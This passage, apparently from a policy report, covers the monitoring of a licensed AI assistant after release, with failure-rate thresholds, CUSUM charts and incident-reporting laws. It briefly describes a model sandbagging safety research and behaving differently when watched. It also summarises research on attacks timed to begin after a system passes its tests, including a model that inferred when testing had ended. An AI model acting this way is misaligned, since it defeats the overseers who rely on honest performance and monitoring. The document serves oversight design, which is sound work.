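A regulator can fix part of this by writing definitions into the licence. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes how the lack of an agreed definition of fairness affected the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants because its false positive rate differed by race. The developer answered that the software was fair by another standard, under which a given score should mean the same for every group. Each side could support its case with the same data. The example assistant's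 licence should therefore define a serious failure in detail, with borderline examples, before anyone has a stake in how many failures are counted.

### Logs, classifiers, readers and tests

Usage logs are the developer's basic record. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four meter each request and can trace it to a customer account. Developers can use logs to detect sudden changes in volume and unusual accounts, and to see which tools a model used, but they can't learn from them what happened afterwards, such as whether a user acted on bad advice.

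Logs also expire. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and some business customers can arrange for it to keep no content. Google's standard period is 90 days. Under a 30-day limit, an auditor who arrives 45 days after a fault began may find the first two weeks of evidence deleted. A licence can require the developer to keep flagged conversations for longer.

Gaps in the logs can also make the failure rate look lower than it is. Suppose a tenth of the assistant's conversations leave no usable log. If the developer counts failures in the other nine tenths but divides by all 10 million conversations, it will report a true rate of 10 failures per million as 9.

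An automated classifier is a program, often a language model, that scores each conversation for signs of a particular failure. Only a classifier can examine all 10 million conversations a day, but it tends to miss kinds of failure it wasn't trained to recognize, and it can miss a harmful project that a user has split into several innocent-looking conversations. The developer also chooses the score at which a conversation counts as a failure. If the developer raises that cut-off so that the classifier misses three failures in ten, the reported rate drops from 10 to 7 even though the assistant's behavior has not changed. The regulator should require notice of any change to the classifier and have the developer run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks.

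Automated monitors have a harder task when the model conceals the failure. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research and present it as its best effort. Rao and colleagues list such deception as an unsolved problem, since a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching. A monitor that searches for suspicious signs will find few in work that is just worse than it should be. Giving the model tasks of known difficulty and measuring the results helps more than searching for such signs.

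Human readers can judge context that a classifier misses, such as whether a user was joking or in real distress, but they are slow. At 10 serious failures per million conversations, a random sample needs 100,000 conversations to contain one failure on average, and someone reading 300 a day would take 333 working days to finish it. Readers are more useful for checking the classifier, by confirming or rejecting what it flagged and looking for missed failures among conversations that scored just below the cut-off.

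The people who read the conversations also make mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which human overseers failed to notice inaccurate outputs or introduced their own biases. The developer usually employs the readers and writes their instructions, so it can lower the count of harmful cases by telling them to treat doubtful ones as harmless. If two people judge the same conversations separately, the regulator can at least see how often they disagree.

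A repeated test suite is a fixed set of prompts that the developer runs on each new version of the model. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in the score points to a change in the model. The failure rate in live use is harder to interpret because users also change their behaviour. A suite misses whatever its writers did not think of, and some models can tell when they are being tested. The developer controls the suite and could train the model on its prompts, or run the suite five times and report the best result. To prevent this, the regulator can keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly.

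### Complaints, business customers, researchers and incident reports

User complaints can reveal harm that doesn't show up in logs, such as advice that turned out to be wrong a week later. They reveal almost no misuse, because someone the assistant helped to plan a crime has no reason to complain. Even users with a grievance often don't complain, and Rao and colleagues note that users may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can. If one in 50 users who meet a serious failure complains, the assistant's 100 serious failures a day will produce two complaints. The developer designs the complaint form, so it can hide the link to the form or file serious complaints under "answer quality".

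AI systems harm some people who never use them, such as job applicants whom an employer's software rejects. These people have no complaint button, so they need a channel outside the company. The FRONTIER Act would create one for the most serious events by letting any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary in confidence. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose which reports from the public to review.

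Businesses that build products on a model see consequences that its developer cannot, such as what happened after a hospital's software acted on an answer. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, found that knowledge of how people use AI is scattered among the firms that host models, the firms that build applications and the users themselves. The law can restrict sharing because activity logs may contain personal data, and developers' privacy promises to business customers can restrict it too. These customers also have reasons to keep quiet about embarrassing faults. The licence should require developers to include a duty to report problems in their customer contracts, because a developer that prefers not to know can otherwise leave it out.

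Outside researchers usually have what Vadlamani and colleagues call black-box access: they can send prompts and see answers but cannot look inside the system. They are good at finding failures that nobody in the company thought to look for, but they cannot tell how common a failure is because they do not see other people's conversations. The developer can close their accounts for breaking its terms of use, which often forbid the probing that finds faults. It could also recognize their accounts and give them safer answers, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. A licence can protect good-faith research, and researchers can test through ordinary accounts so that they are harder to recognize.

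An incident report describes one serious event and can explain its cause in more detail than any statistic. Reports miss slow harms that slightly affect thousands of people, because no single case looks serious. Public databases of AI incidents do not fill this gap, because each uses its own criteria and, as one of NIST's participants complained, they depend heavily on news coverage. The developer is normally the first to decide whether an event meets the legal definition for an official report, and it can play down an event by calling it a near miss.

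A developer could slant any one of these sources fairly easily, but it is harder to slant all of them consistently. The regulator should therefore look for discrepancies between them. If the classifier's count stays at 10 per million while complaints double, either users have become more demanding or the classifier is missing something it used to catch. That would justify a for-cause examination, even if the reported rate is far below the ceiling.

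### Monitoring duties in the EU

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The provider must actively collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from the organizations that use it, to check that it still meets the requirements it had to satisfy before sale. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems.

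The article lets providers choose most of the measures in their own plans, so a weak plan could technically comply. The article will also have little practical effect until the Act's postponed high-risk rules start to apply.

General-purpose models fall under other articles of the Act, and developers can comply with those by following the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI. Under its safety chapter, signatories should keep gathering evidence about a model after release, for example through user feedback, and give independent evaluators access for this purpose. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The chapter concentrates on four severe risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of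 control. It would not cover many of the failures that a licence might forbid.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the European AI Office:

- Two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- Ten days for a death
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

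Developers have more time to report a death than a power cut, presumably because it takes longer to establish that a model was involved. They must send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reports must describe any relevant patterns that monitoring had detected, which is useful because it obliges developers to disclose warning signs in their own data.

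### American deadlines for reporting incidents

Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024 that AI companies reported incidents only through voluntary programmes. California has since made reporting compulsory, and New York's requirement takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | When it has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
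| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to law enforcement |

New York's amended act imposes the 24-hour duty, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. The FRONTIER Act would override both states' deadlines, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

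If a fault continues until the report is due, the example assistant, at 30 serious failures per million, would produce 900 serious failures under a 72-hour deadline and 4,500 under a 15-day deadline.

When the reporting period starts matters about as much as how long it lasts. If the 72 hours begin only when the developer "determines" that an incident has occurred, a slow internal inquiry postpones the deadline. The governor's memo of December 2025, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described the New York deadline that way. The final wording, quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, adds the "reasonable belief" test, which closes the loophole if the state counts from whichever moment comes first. California's word "discovering" is more open to dispute.

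Developers can also dispute what counts as an incident. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) cites a precedent from cybersecurity, where the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022.

Even with a settled definition, these laws cover only rare and serious events, so a licensing regulator has to use the licence to find out how often ordinary failures occur.

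The laws are more useful for models that a company uses only internally, because these have no customers to complain. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. RAISE and the FRONTIER Act impose similar duties.

### Analyzing conversations without exposing them

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of these conversations would limit political freedom. A regulator can learn how often a system fails without reading the conversations, because several methods can produce totals without revealing individual users.

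Anthropic's Clio tool shows analysts broad patterns in conversations. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The tool then groups similar summaries, drops groups that are too small, and gives analysts a description of each remaining group. Clio can reveal uses of a system that nobody expected, but Rao and colleagues report a trade-off between privacy and detail, which matters for rare failures. If such a tool hid every group of fewer than 1,000 conversations a week, analysts would not see the example assistant's 700 weekly serious failures, even if all 700 were alike.

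Classifiers are better for counting. The developer can run one during a conversation and store only the result, which works even for customers whose conversations it does not keep. But without the conversation, nobody can later check whether the classifier was right. The developer could ask some users for permission to keep their conversations for checking, though people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

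Removing names from conversations protects users less than it seems to. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that software for detecting personal information mostly missed sensitive details in sexually explicit stories that users wrote with chatbots. The time of a conversation and a description of what happened in it can also be enough to identify someone. It is safer to keep the data on the developer's servers and have outside researchers send their analysis there, so that they receive only the totals and never see a conversation.

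For the example assistant, a sensible arrangement would give the regulator daily totals and let a few outside auditors read a limited sample of raw conversations under strict confidentiality. The auditors need to see the originals because a developer could otherwise cite privacy to stop anyone from checking its figures.

### Models with published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. The developer receives no logs from those copies, so it cannot classify the conversations or count the failures. As one participant told NIST, open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." Users can also fine-tune a copy to weaken the safeguards the developer trained into it.

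Suppose the developer of the example assistant published the model's weights, and a quarter of all use moved to other people's computers. The developer would still see 7.5 million conversations a day and report 10 serious failures per million, or 75 a day. If users had removed the safeguards and their copies failed at a rate of 100 per million, the other 2.5 million conversations would contain 250 failures. The combined rate would be 32.5 per million, far above the ceiling, even though the developer's report was accurate for the conversations it could see.

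According to the governor's memo, New York's law lets a developer describe the limits of what it knows in its incident report when an unaffiliated party has modified the model. This is fair to the developer, but it leaves the regulator with little information.

Other sources can fill part of the gap. Cloud companies that host open models have their own logs, and a regulator could ask them for totals. Researchers can download popular modified versions and test them without the developer's permission, which is an advantage over closed models. Public download counts show roughly which versions deserve attention. None of these sources covers copies that people run privately, which Ansari treats as a gap in monitoring that depends on commercial providers.

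A regulator should decide whether to allow publication before it happens. It could require the developer to show that the model stays within acceptable risk even after skilled outsiders have tried to remove its safeguards.

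## Setting the thresholds that flag a problem

A flagging threshold is the point at which monitoring results require someone to act. If the threshold is low, a system with no fault will sometimes cross it by chance, and the developer will spend days looking for a problem that does not exist. If it is high, a real fault can continue for longer before anyone has to respond. Better data reduce both errors, but with a given amount of data, the regulator can reduce false alarms only by missing more faults.

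The two errors do different amounts of harm. When the example assistant runs at 20 serious failures per million conversations instead of 10, each day of delay allows 100 more serious failures. A false alarm that leads only to a closer look takes some staff time, while one that suspends the service costs the developer about $5.5 million a day. Low thresholds should therefore trigger only mild responses, such as a closer look, for which the regulator can tolerate some false alarms. A threshold that suspends a service should be high enough that a healthy system almost never crosses it.

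### What a threshold can measure

Most thresholds in a licence will be limits on rates, such as 15 or 20 serious failures per million conversations. These limits suit faults that happen often enough to measure.

Some events are so grave that a single case should flag a problem. One example is the assistant giving someone working instructions for a nerve agent. A threshold of one needs no statistics, and a false alarm can arise only if the report is wrong, so the regulator should first quickly check the facts. A period without such an event is weak evidence of safety, because after 100 days the true rate could still be as high as one every 33 days.

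For a dangerous capability, the threshold is a test score, such as solving half the tasks in a test of finding software flaws. These scores are uncertain, so the threshold should be well below the level that worries the regulator. For example, a model that solves 45 of 100 tasks could have a true success rate between about 35 and 55 percent.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that passing a targeted set of safety tests does not certify that a system is robust, although finding a failure proves that it is not. A regulator also cannot compare test scores with a maximum failure rate set for live use. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, but the company had deliberately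 chosen hard cases and warned that error rates on them do not represent ordinary use.

The regulator can also compare a system with its own past performance. This can reveal a decline long before the system reaches its ceiling, but the regulator must state how large a drop it will tolerate, because performance always varies a little. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an alarm that goes off when performance falls by more than a chosen amount. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for one test of whether the incoming data have changed and a separate test of whether the system has got worse. A rise in medical questions, for example, changes the incoming data, but the assistant may be answering them as well as ever. Plans for surveillance after deployment are rare even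 in medicine. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had one.

A baseline can mislead if data collection methods change. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early test of the American vaccine monitoring system. Researchers tried it on an older whooping-cough vaccine that they expected to cause more seizures than its replacement, but the older vaccine appeared safer. Recorded seizure rates had changed greatly over the years, most likely because clinics had become better at collecting data.

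A moving baseline can also hide a slow rise in failures. If the regulator compares each month only with the month before and flags rises of more than 10 percent, a failure rate that grows by 9 percent a month will almost double in eight months without being flagged. The licence should keep the failure rate at the time of licensing as a fixed baseline.

### Why most flagged conversations are harmless

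Suppose the example assistant's classifier catches 90 percent of serious failures and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations. The assistant has about 10 million harmless conversations and 100 serious failures a day, so the classifier would catch about 90 failures and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless conversations.

| | At 10 per million | At 20 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures a day | 100 | 200 |
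| Serious failures that the classifier flags | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless conversations that it flags | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| All flagged conversations | about 10,090 | about 10,180 |
| Real failures among 2,000 flagged conversations, chosen at random | about 18 | about 35 |

At the lower rate, fewer than one flagged conversation in 100 contains a real failure, because the base rate (how common failures are to begin with) is so low. OpenAI faces a similar problem. It estimated that 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It compared detecting them to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

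The total number of flagged conversations is almost useless as a warning. When the failure rate doubles, the total rises by less than 1 percent. The total would rise by about as much if the failure rate stayed the same but the classifier flagged 0.101 percent of harmless conversations instead of 0.1 percent.

The standard correction for classifier errors subtracts the wrong-flag rate from the share of conversations flagged, then divides by the catch rate minus the wrong-flag rate. With the figures above, it gives the right answer of 10 per million. But if the developer believes the wrong-flag rate is 0.101 percent when it is really 0.1 percent, the corrected failure rate is about −1 per million, which is impossible. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for pregnant people, had the same problem because its automatic search flagged only a fraction of a percent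 of the reports. It applied the correction only within the flagged reports, where positive cases were common enough for it to work, and measured the rest separately.

Without the classifier, reviewers would need to read a random sample of about 1.2 million conversations to distinguish a rate of 10 serious failures per million from a rate of 20 with reasonable confidence. That sample would contain 12 failures on average at the lower rate and 24 at the higher. If the regulator flagged any system with 19 or more failures in the sample, it would wrongly flag a system with the lower rate about 4 percent of the time and correctly flag one with the higher rate about 87 percent of the time. At 2,000 conversations a day, the reading would take 600 days.

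If the readers take their 2,000 conversations a day from the flagged ones instead, they will find about 18 real failures a day at the lower rate and 35 at the higher, so they will detect a doubling within days. This takes about seven people, each reading 300 conversations a day.

To estimate the failure rate, the regulator has to scale the readers' count up to all the flagged conversations and then allow for the 10 percent of failures that the classifier misses. If the true rate is 10 per million, readers will confirm about 125 failures a week, and the estimated rate will fall between about 8 and 12 per million in 95 weeks out of 100. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to raise the seven-day average to 15, the oversight plan's first threshold.

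The estimate depends on the 90 percent figure, which someone has to measure. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) shows how hard this is when real cases are rare. Reviewers read both flagged and unflagged transcripts, aiming for 25 of each from every benchmark. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, so their estimates of how many violations the scanner caught had wide margins of error. If the assistant's classifier caught only 60 percent of failures, an estimated rate of 10 per million would mean a true rate of 15 per million.

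### Choosing the number

Even if the failure rate stays at 10 per million, the number of failures the readers find will vary from day to day. It will average 18, and on most days it will be between 13 and 22. The table shows what would happen if the regulator raised a flag whenever the day's count reached a fixed number.

| Raise a flag at | False alarms at 10 per million | Chance of missing a rate of 20 on a given day |
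|---|---|---|
| 25 confirmed failures | About 23 a year | 3 percent |
| 30 confirmed failures | About 2 a year | 16 percent |
| 36 confirmed failures | About one in 27 years | 52 percent |

A threshold of 30 is sensible for a response as mild as a phone call to the developer. It would lead to only two needless calls a year, and it would probably flag a doubled rate on the first or second day. A threshold of 25 would produce a false alarm about every two weeks, and people who receive that many soon stop taking them seriously.

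### What the classifier misses entirely

Reading only flagged conversations can miss new kinds of failure. If an update creates one that the classifier has never seen and doesn't flag, the assistant could produce thousands of these failures a day while the readers kept confirming 18 of the old kind.

The regulator should therefore also have people read a small random sample of unflagged conversations. An audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, shows how this works and how little a small sample can prove. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A language model searched the conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed the ones it flagged that Ash's own safety classifier had not. They confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 cases, though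 in 77 of them Ash had still given the user crisis resources.

To check the language model, clinicians who could not see its results read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicide risk or self-harm, and the model had flagged all six, but Stamatis and colleagues calculate that this result is also consistent with a model that catches only 54 percent of cases. The chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. By the same arithmetic as for tests before release, finding no failures in 600 conversations puts an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5 percent, on missed crises. That is 5,000 per million, or 250 times the example assistant's ceiling.

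If the assistant's readers also checked 500 random unflagged conversations a day and found no failures in a month (15,000 conversations), the regulator could be confident only that the classifier was missing fewer than 200 failures per million conversations. A sample this size can reveal a high rate of missed failures, but a new kind of failure that occurs 20 times per million could go undetected for most of a year.

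Choosing where to sample can greatly shorten the time needed to flag a problem. If the regulator suspects a new tool that appears in 5 percent of conversations, it can draw all 500 samples from those conversations. If every new failure involves the tool, this cuts the time from 300 days to 15.

### Checking every day without constant false alarms

Scientists often accept a result as real if chance would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. A regulator that applied this standard once a day would have a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a month if nothing were wrong. The problem remains if the regulator adds each day's data to a growing total. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as the data arrive is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

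One remedy is to divide the 5 percent among all the planned checks, which statisticians call alpha spending. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes a version for drugs and vaccines in which researchers calculate the threshold in advance from the number of planned checks and the data they expect at each. Researchers in South Korea used the same method to monitor COVID-19 vaccines every month, according to *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*.

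For the example assistant, splitting 5 percent equally across 365 separate daily checks would leave about 0.014 percent for each. The regulator would have to raise the threshold to 36 confirmed failures, and would then miss a doubled rate on more than half of days. Separate checks also ignore how evidence adds up across days. Two weeks of moderately bad days are strong evidence of a fault even if no single day is.

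Sequential tests let evidence build up. Zhou and colleagues describe one family of these tests as a betting game. An auditor starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the system is within its limits. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so the auditor cannot expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. With α at 5 percent, the auditor raises a flag on reaching 20 units. The auditor can check after every observation, choose the next test based on the last, and stop at any time. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, this method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

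A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is simpler and suits daily counts. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard formula:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *Y*ₜ − *k*)

Here *Y*ₜ is the day's count, *C*ₜ is the running total, which starts at zero, and *k* is a reference value between the normal count and the count that the regulator wants to detect. On a normal day the count is usually below *k*, so the total falls or stays at zero. When the rate rises, the excess accumulates until the total passes a limit, *h*, and the regulator raises a flag. If λ₀ is the normal average count and λ₁ the average to detect, the usual choice is:

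*k* = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)

For the example assistant, λ₀ is about 18 and λ₁ about 35, so *k* is about 25.6. Suppose the regulator sets *h* at 10, and the readers confirm 19 failures on Monday and 16 on Tuesday. Both are below *k*, so the total stays at zero. An update overnight doubles the failure rate. Wednesday's 30 failures raise the total to 4.4, and Thursday's 33 raise it to 11.8, which triggers a flag.

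With these settings, false alarms would be at least two and a half years apart on average, and a doubled rate would usually trigger a flag within two days. The chart's main advantage is that it detects smaller rises sooner. If the rate rose only to 15 per million, the chart would take about a week on average to flag it, compared with three weeks for a daily threshold of 36.

The regulator sets *h* by choosing the average gap between false alarms. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, a study of German hospitals, gave every hospital the same chance of a false alarm, which meant wider limits for hospitals with more patients. One large hospital passed with adverse events in a third of its cases on one measure, while a smaller one triggered an alarm at 29 percent. Treating AI systems this way would mean tolerating more harm from the most popular ones,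 so the regulator should also keep a fixed ceiling on harm alongside the chart.

The chart also depends on a good estimate of the normal count. Heidema and colleagues found that when people treat an estimated baseline as exact, there is a 40 to 60 percent chance that false alarms will be more frequent than planned. A month of reading gives the assistant's regulator about 535 confirmed failures, enough to estimate the baseline to within about 9 percent. For a type of failure that occurs once every ten days, even 1,000 days of data leave a lot of uncertainty. Heidema and colleagues offer a method that sets *h* higher to allow for this uncertainty. When they tried it on past reports of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in travellers, it detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

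A flag from a CUSUM chart shows that the count has changed, but not why. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which applied such charts to newborns' health scores, advises investigators to check the data for errors first. For the assistant, investigators would check whether the developer has changed the classifier or the readers' instructions before looking for a fault in the model.

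### Faults that wait until the test is over

The calculations so far assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. In October 2026, Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, worked out what happens if an adversary waits. The adversary could be an outsider who can alter the information that an AI agent receives from its tools, so the model itself need not be deceptive. The result rests on these assumptions:

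- Until the system passes its test, the adversary leaves it alone, and its results look exactly like those of a system that nobody is attacking.
- The adversary can see when the system has passed.
- The adversary keeps its access afterwards.
- The pass is permanent, and nobody inspects what the system does next.

Under these conditions, an adversary can cause at least *H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − γ) extra failures on average, where *H* is the number of uses after the test, *v* is the failure rate under attack, *p* is the ordinary failure rate, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that an unattacked system passes. Suppose healthy systems pass the test 95 percent of the time, and an attack after a pass raises the example assistant's failure rate from 10 to 100 per million. Over 30 days without inspection, the attack would cause an average of about 25,700 extra serious failures. The harm grows in proportion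 to the time without inspection, and a longer or cleverer test does not reduce it if healthy systems still pass as often.

Stricter tests also need many more trials, because halving the margin that a test must detect roughly quadruples the number required. In one of Singh's robot simulations, the normal event rate was 45 percent. Ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would have taken about 23,000 trials, but the experiment was limited to 40.

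Singh also ran the attack in another robot simulation. The system passed the test after three trials, and in 34 of the next 36 trials the robots received commands that brought them closer together than a set distance. The test was lenient because it ruled out only event rates of 88 percent or more, but the proof holds for any test. In simulated banking tasks, agents broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of 191 without it.

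Hiding the end of the test gives only limited protection. Singh gave a language model that controlled the attack a series of clues about whether testing was still going on, each correct 80 percent of the time. The model's estimate of the chance that testing had ended averaged 7 percent during the test and 74 percent afterwards.

The remedy is to keep monitoring after approval, with the power to withdraw that approval. Singh tested a sequential monitor that permanently stopped the system once the evidence of a raised failure rate was strong enough. Over 24 planned tasks, average violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its running total. Part of this drop came from stopping early, because the system completed only about 12 tasks on average. Violations per completed task fell less, from 0.50 to about 0.31. The monitor raised no false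 alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

This is a strong argument for oversight after release, but the monitor needs trustworthy records of what happened, and an attacker who can fool the assistant's classifier can also fool any monitor that relies on it. Singh's mathematical guarantee is also weak for rare failures. For one day of the assistant's conversations, with a reference rate of 20 failures per million, the formula would allow about 250,000 failures above the expected 200. A real monitor would probably stop the service far sooner, but the regulator could not cite the guarantee as proof of that.

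### How developers can game a threshold

Participants in NIST's workshops on monitoring raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it to control something (recorded by Rao and colleagues). The problem predates modern AI. Vadlamani and colleagues cite a 1990s dispute in which the software firm Pendragon accused Sun Microsystems of manipulating its results on a speed test for Java software.

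The easiest way to game a failure rate is to change what counts as a failure. Even honest experts disagree about difficult cases. OpenAI found that clinicians judging ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If graders follow lenient instructions on doubtful cases and count a quarter fewer failures, a true rate of 26 per million is reported as 19.5, just under the ceiling.

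When there are few events, reclassifying one can change whether a flag is raised. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example in which four people fall ill after a vaccination, all in the four weeks when the vaccine could be to blame. If the vaccine were harmless, the chance of this would be 1.2 percent, which is low enough to raise a flag. If someone later moves one case outside the four weeks, the chance rises to 11 percent, which is too high. Silva and Maro propose deciding in advance how many events might later change, and setting the threshold to allow for that. The regulator should also require the developer to keep the original labels, with the date and reason for each change.

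Changing the classifier's cut-off can distort the figures even when no one intends to deceive. In September 2025, the audit of Ash counted a conversation as flagged if the language model marked it in at least one of four runs, and found 576 in a sample of 10,000. In December it required at least three of four, and found 224. Of the September conversations, 318 had been marked only once or twice, so the December rule would have flagged 258. The real fall was therefore about 13 percent, rather than the 61 percent suggested by the original counts. Readers can make this correction because Stamatis and colleagues disclosed the change.

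A developer could also hide failures by making its classifier look more cautious. Suppose it lowers the cut-off so that the classifier catches 95 percent of failures but wrongly flags 0.3 percent of harmless conversations. The classifier now flags about 30,000 conversations a day, and the 2,000 that people read will contain about 6 real failures instead of 18. Even if the true failure rate doubled, the readers would find only about 13. The licence should therefore apply its thresholds to the estimated rate, which accounts for how many conversations the classifier flagged. Whenever the developer moves the cut-off, the regulator also has to recalculate *k* and *h* for the CUSUM chart.

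A developer can stay just under a threshold without manipulating anything. If the first threshold is a seven-day average of 15, the developer could let the rate settle at 14.9 and save money on safety. That would cause about 17,900 more serious failures a year than a rate of 10. A CUSUM chart is a good defence because it adds up small excesses over time. With the settings above, it would flag a rate of 14.9 after about a week.

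### Who should set and revise thresholds

Developers know their systems best and have the data to set the thresholds, but they also bear the consequences of every flag, which gives them an incentive to be lenient. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. Auditors who set the thresholds have a similar conflict of interest if the developer pays them.

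The regulator should set the ceiling, because deciding how many serious failures society will accept is a value judgement that someone publicly accountable should make. It should also decide how often it will accept a false alarm. Statisticians can then work out the sample size, *k* and *h* from those choices, and the licence can refer to an existing international standard for the method. iTeh Standards' *Control charts* describes one that covers decision rules for CUSUM charts and how to calculate the average time between alarms. The developer should supply the baseline data, and outside auditors should check them, since a developer that exaggerates its failure rate at licensing can let its system get worse later without triggering an alarm.

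Vadlamani and colleagues point out that safety still lacks an agreed specification like those for some forms of discrimination. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American hiring guidelines, for example, officials generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but employers can calculate in advance whether they meet it. An AI regulator will have to begin with similarly rough thresholds and improve them as data come in.

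Publishing the thresholds makes them easier to game, but keeping them secret would leave developers unsure what the law requires. Singh's monitor reduced violations even when the attacker could see exactly how it worked, which suggests that a well-designed test can still work after it is published. The regulator can publish the ceiling, the formula and the response, but keep secret which conversations its readers will sample.

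Thresholds also need rules for revision. The regulator should be able to tighten one whenever new evidence justifies it. It should loosen one only at a scheduled review, with published reasons, and never while a flag is open, because that is when the developer will press hardest for a change. If the definition of a serious failure changes, readers should label the same set of past conversations under both the old and new wording, so the regulator can restate the baseline and continue the comparison.

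Growth in use is another reason to review the ceiling. If the example assistant's traffic doubles to 20 million conversations a day, the ceiling of 20 per million will allow 400 serious failures a day instead of 200, although nobody has decided that the public should accept more harm. The licence could also limit the total, say to 250 a day, and require the regulator to reconsider the ceiling when failures reach that limit.

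## How often to review a system

A CUSUM chart can flag a doubled failure rate within days, but only if the classifier recognizes the failures. A review can find faults that daily counts miss, such as a new kind of failure that the classifier doesn't detect or a safety check that staff have stopped doing. Each review takes weeks of work by auditors and the developer's staff, so the regulator has to decide how often a review is worth that effort.

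### Intervals in current laws and proposals

American laws and bills mostly set reviews at six- or twelve-month intervals. ARI, however, wants developers to file quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance for outside audits and calls for extensive continuous monitoring at the upper two.

| Law or proposal | What happens | How often |
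|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside audit of a large developer's compliance with the law | Every year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Outside audit of compliance with the developer's own framework | Every year |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | IVO report on whether the framework and practices are adequate | At least every six months |
| ARI blueprint | Developer's filing on the automation of its AI research | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change |
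| *Frontier AI Auditing*, upper two levels | Monitoring by outside auditors | Continuously |

In Illinois, the duty to have a safety framework does not begin until 2028, when the audits also begin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

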